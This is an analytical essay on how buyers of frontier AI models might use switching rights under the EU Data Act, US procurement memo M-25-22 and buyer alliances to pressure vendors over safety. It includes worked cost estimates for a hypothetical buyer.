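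Locke's kind of help is less useful here, since most buyers know far less than the vendor about how to test or secure a frontier model. They can still help in areas they understand, as the banks did when they worked with Anthropic on storing customer data. But a vendor that cuts its tests short to release a model sooner probably doesn't do so for lack of knowledge.

Clothing companies have also combined their influence. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,000 people, 29 companies, including Gap, Walmart and Target, formed an alliance on factory safety. According to *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, they bought most of the clothing that North America imported from Bangladesh. They agreed to enforce a local law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, so they did not have to negotiate their own standard.

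In an experiment with the alliance, Boudreau (2021) found that enforcement led to improvements without significantly reducing the factories' efficiency. Only the better-managed factories improved, and workers at the poorly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs.

A similar group of AI buyers would need to include a vendor's largest customers. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so together they have almost as much leverage over it as Gap alone had over many of the factories that supplied it.

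## European and US rules meant to make switching easier

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives every buyer of cloud services exit terms that few could negotiate alone. Its switching rules have applied since September 12, 2025, and bind both European and American providers that serve customers in the EU. The US government has taken a narrower approach, telling federal agencies what to ask for when they buy AI.

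### What cloud providers must do

The Data Act regulates "data processing services," meaning on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can configure and that expand or shrink with their needs. These services include basic infrastructure such as rented servers and storage, platforms for building software, and finished software that customers use online. Providers have to let customers leave on these terms:

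| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months |
| Transition to the new service | At most 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can justify the delay on technical grounds |
| Extension by the customer | Once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate |
| Time to retrieve data afterwards | At least 30 days |
| Charges for switching | No more than the provider's direct costs, and none from January 12, 2027 |

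The contract stays in force during the transition, and the provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the right to switch as a right to terminate for convenience, so a customer could use it to leave over a vendor's safety conduct, even partway through a fixed-term contract. The invented buyer's $4 million move would take forty people five months, longer than the standard notice and transition periods combined, but the company could extend the transition and keep its old service until the move was finished.

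Providers of basic infrastructure have a stronger duty. They must take all reasonable measures to help the customer reach "functional equivalence," which means that the new service gives a materially comparable result from the same input for features that both services offer. They do not have to rebuild the customer's service on a rival's system. An AI buyer would like functional equivalence from a replacement model, but the duty almost certainly does not apply to a company that sells access to a model, because it sells more than servers and networks.

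Providers of platforms and software must instead offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no common standard exists, export the customer's data in a structured, machine-readable format. The first duty adds little because frontier vendors already publish instructions for connecting to their models.

The difference in duties partly reflects what is technically possible. WIK-Consult's *Classification of Data Processing Services for the Purposes of Switching Providers*, a study for Germany's network regulator, drew on interviews with cloud providers and customers, who generally thought it feasible to move a single infrastructure service to another provider. Platforms and especially software were harder to move, because customers configure them in their own ways and they follow fewer common standards. AI agents are hard to move for the same two reasons.

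### Whether access to a model counts as a cloud service

The Data Act's definition of a data processing service does not mention AI models, and lawyers and regulators have interpreted it differently. The Maltese lawyer Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model businesses reach through an API is hard to exclude. These customers sign up by themselves, pay by the token and can increase their use at will, so in substance they are buying computing. The law firm Heuking (2026) also considers the definition broad enough, in principle, to include AI services.

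A frontier vendor could counter that the invented buyer pays for answers to its customers' questions and has no interest in the computers that produce them. Music streaming is similar, because the service uses a great deal of computing but its subscribers pay for the music. *Data processing service*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, excludes services like this, where the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible. The Dutch competition authority took a similar view in draft guidance in October. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority reads the Act as requiring that the customer use the service precisely for its access to shared computing capacity.

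Gauci accepts this argument for ordinary consumer chatbots, but thinks it is weaker for business versions that let a company manage users, control how long data is kept and run fine-tuned models. The Dutch authority also wants regulators to interpret unclear parts of the definition broadly. A court would probably treat a business API as a data processing service, but the Dutch guidance is provisional and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

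The Act most clearly covers buyers who get the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, because the underlying cloud is already a data processing service. The switching rights then apply against Amazon. A company that replaces Claude with another model on Bedrock has not changed providers under the Act, so the rights don't help it, though it also needs them less.

### What an AI buyer could take with it

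A departing customer can take its "exportable data." The Act defines this as the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. The definition leaves out anything that intellectual property rights protect or that is a trade secret of the provider or a third party. If a model API is a data processing service, the rules apply to the invented buyer's application roughly as follows:

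| Item | Can the buyer demand it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts stored with the vendor | Yes | They are the buyer's input |
| Conversation logs | Yes, though one lawyer disputes the answers | They combine input, output and metadata |
| Fine-tuning examples | Yes | The buyer supplied them |
| Weights of the vendor's base model | No | They are the vendor's protected property |
| Changes to the weights from fine-tuning | Disputed | The buyer's examples helped produce them |
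| Agent memory kept as text | Yes | The buyer's use generated it |
| Agent memory kept as an internal index | Disputed | The vendor may claim a trade secret |

The buyer has the better argument in the dispute over logs, because the definition that governs switching expressly includes output data. Gauci, who raised the dispute, writes that the Act gives buyers no way to get a model's outputs, citing a passage in its introduction that excludes information derived through "proprietary, complex algorithms." But that passage is about data from connected products, such as cars and industrial machines. A vendor might still withhold a model's hidden reasoning as a trade secret, and a buyer cannot export logs the vendor has already deleted.

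Fine-tuned weights are the hardest case. The buyer could argue that it helped generate the changes to the weights by supplying thousands of its own examples. The vendor could reply that the changes reveal how its model works, and the Act does not require providers to transfer assets that are protected by intellectual property rights or contain trade secrets. The Act also gives customers a right to move applications and other "digital assets," but only those they may use independently of the contract they are leaving. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model normally has no right to use it independently of that contract.

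Winning this dispute would help the buyer little, because the changes are useless without the original model. A company that used a cloud platform to fine-tune an open model is in a much stronger position. If the model's license lets the company run it anywhere, the company can argue that the fine-tuned version is an asset it may use independently of the cloud contract.

A similar distinction applies to agent memory. A buyer can demand an agent's written record that a customer prefers refunds by bank transfer, and give it to another model. If the vendor has converted the same fact into a list of numbers, it may be able to exempt the list as internal data, provided this does not impede or delay the switch. The buyer should insist on the original text, because a rival's model could not use the numbers.

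The ban on switching charges will save an AI buyer very little, because text takes up so few gigabytes. Five million conversations averaging 10 kilobytes come to 50 gigabytes, which would cost $5 to transfer at an assumed price of ten cents a gigabyte. The ban is worth much more to a company with large stores of video or scientific data.

Customers still face other expenses when they switch. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) includes among these testing and reconnecting applications, paying two providers during the move, and rebuilding any feature that the new provider lacks. The Act ends data transfer charges for customers who leave, but providers can still charge their actual transfer costs when a customer regularly uses two clouds side by side. Those charges would add little to the cost of running a customer-service application.

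### Early-termination penalties and committed spending

The January ban does not cover early-termination penalties. The Data Act's introduction accepts them in fixed-term contracts if they are "proportionate," but the Act does not define the word, so it is unclear how much a customer would have to pay to leave a long contract early.

Without a right to terminate, the invented buyer's threshold for leaving was $16 million, including $10 million in remaining fees. Suppose the buyer is European and has the statutory right to terminate. If a penalty of 25% of the remaining fees counts as proportionate, it would pay $2.5 million and its threshold would fall to $8.5 million, ignoring fees during the notice period. If the penalty were 90%, the threshold would still be $15 million. A court's view of what is proportionate could therefore matter more to this buyer than all the rules on exporting data.

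The switching rules do not mention committed spending. If a customer has promised a cloud provider $20 million over three years and leaves after spending $8 million, the provider may demand the other $12 million. The customer could answer that this is in effect a termination penalty and must be proportionate. That seems the better reading, since a right to leave would mean little if the customer still had to pay for everything it had not used. A legal analysis summarized by PYMNTS likewise warns providers to prepare to refund unused prepaid terms and to explain clearly how they calculate any penalty.

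If access to Claude counts as a data processing service under the EU rules, European customers could probably end Anthropic's discounted multi-year, minimum-spend contracts early, and Anthropic could charge them only a proportionate penalty. Anthropic might then offer European customers smaller discounts.

### Amendments and early compliance

The EU is already negotiating changes to the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital laws. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) identifies cloud switching and trade secrets as the two main disputes over the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, would explicitly allow providers to charge early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. The draft would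 also spare small and medium-sized providers, but not the largest frontier vendors, some duties under existing contracts.

The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that it had agreed on a negotiating position, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two must then agree on a text. None of these changes to the Data Act was law in early December 2026, so switching charges are still due to end on January 12, 2027.

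It is too early to know how well vendors will comply. The Dutch authority had only just consulted providers on its guidance, and said its examples were fictional and not based on market reports. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, the government had published only an outline of its implementing law in February 2026, according to Maples Group's *The EU Data Act's Switching Framework*. On October 29 the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* added ready-made clauses on switching, termination and continuity of service. Companies may use or change these clauses as they like, so a small buyer now at least has a draft to propose to a vendor.

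### What US agencies must ask for

In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single AI vendor. The memorandum applies to contracts whose bidding opened on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date.

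Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive. The memorandum suggests requiring the vendor to transfer knowledge to the agency, make data and models portable, be open about licensing and prices, and give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract. Contracts must also state who owns what and permanently ban the use of non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's consent.

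A right to models produced under a contract could include a fine-tuned model, which the Data Act probably does not let a European buyer take to another vendor. But the memorandum binds agencies and lets them choose the protections, so a vendor can still refuse to hand over a closed model's weights. The agency then has to accept this or find another vendor. Private companies gain no rights from the memorandum, though they can copy its terms.

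Vought also encourages agencies to favor vendors that do not demand minimum spending or offer exclusive discounts, since both make leaving more expensive. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on the format of its data, any date when access will end and a plan for transferring what the vendor owes it. An agency will have more bargaining power if it settles these points in the original contract instead of waiting until it leaves.

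The rules on testing may do more to make switching easier. Agencies must use their own data for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not have access to that data. An agency that builds a test set this way can reuse it on a rival's model. Already having such a test set would save the invented buyer some of the $1 million that testing adds to its switching cost.

The memorandum does not apply to intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems, or common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as word processors. The Pentagon's classified use of Claude would probably have fallen outside it. The memorandum also tells agencies to buy American AI as far as possible, which leaves them fewer vendors to choose from.

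Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies comply. Vought told the General Services Administration to set up an online collection of purchasing tools, which may include standard contract clauses and negotiated prices. Only executive branch agencies can use it. A company that wants to know which exit terms frontier vendors have accepted from the government would have to search individual contracts.

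### The effect on leverage over safety

Rules on moving data only slightly reduce the cost of leaving for a buyer like the invented one. If the right to export the agent's memory saves the buyer $0.2 million, its switching cost falls to $3.8 million and its threshold for leaving falls from $6 million to $5.8 million. The other costs of leaving remain because no law can make two models behave alike.

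A legal right to end a fixed-term contract has a much larger effect. For a European buyer without a contractual right to terminate, the two changes together would lower the threshold from $16 million to $8.3 million, with the penalty of a quarter of the remaining fees. The law also gives this right to all such buyers at once, so more of them could credibly threaten to leave over the same breach.

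However, the penalty also offsets $2.5 million of the $5 million in profit the vendor would lose if the invented buyer left. More than forty such buyers, instead of just over twenty, would then have to leave before the vendor lost more than the $100 million that safer conduct would cost.

Neither set of rules gives a buyer a reason to leave over safety. The Data Act requires providers to disclose export formats, fees and any services that are unusually hard to switch, but not how they test or secure their models. Federal agencies can learn somewhat more, because vendors must give them the time and access to evaluate a system independently. Such an evaluation might find that a model gives dangerous answers, but would not show whether the vendor had skipped tests before release or left the weights easy to steal. The memorandum's examples of reasons to stop using a system are changes in cost,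 the agency's needs, the vendor's requirements and the model's performance.

A legislature that wanted customers to pressure vendors over safety could ban termination penalties when an independent evaluator finds that a vendor has broken a published safety commitment. The European buyer's threshold would then fall from $8.3 million to $5.8 million, and the vendor would lose the full $5 million.
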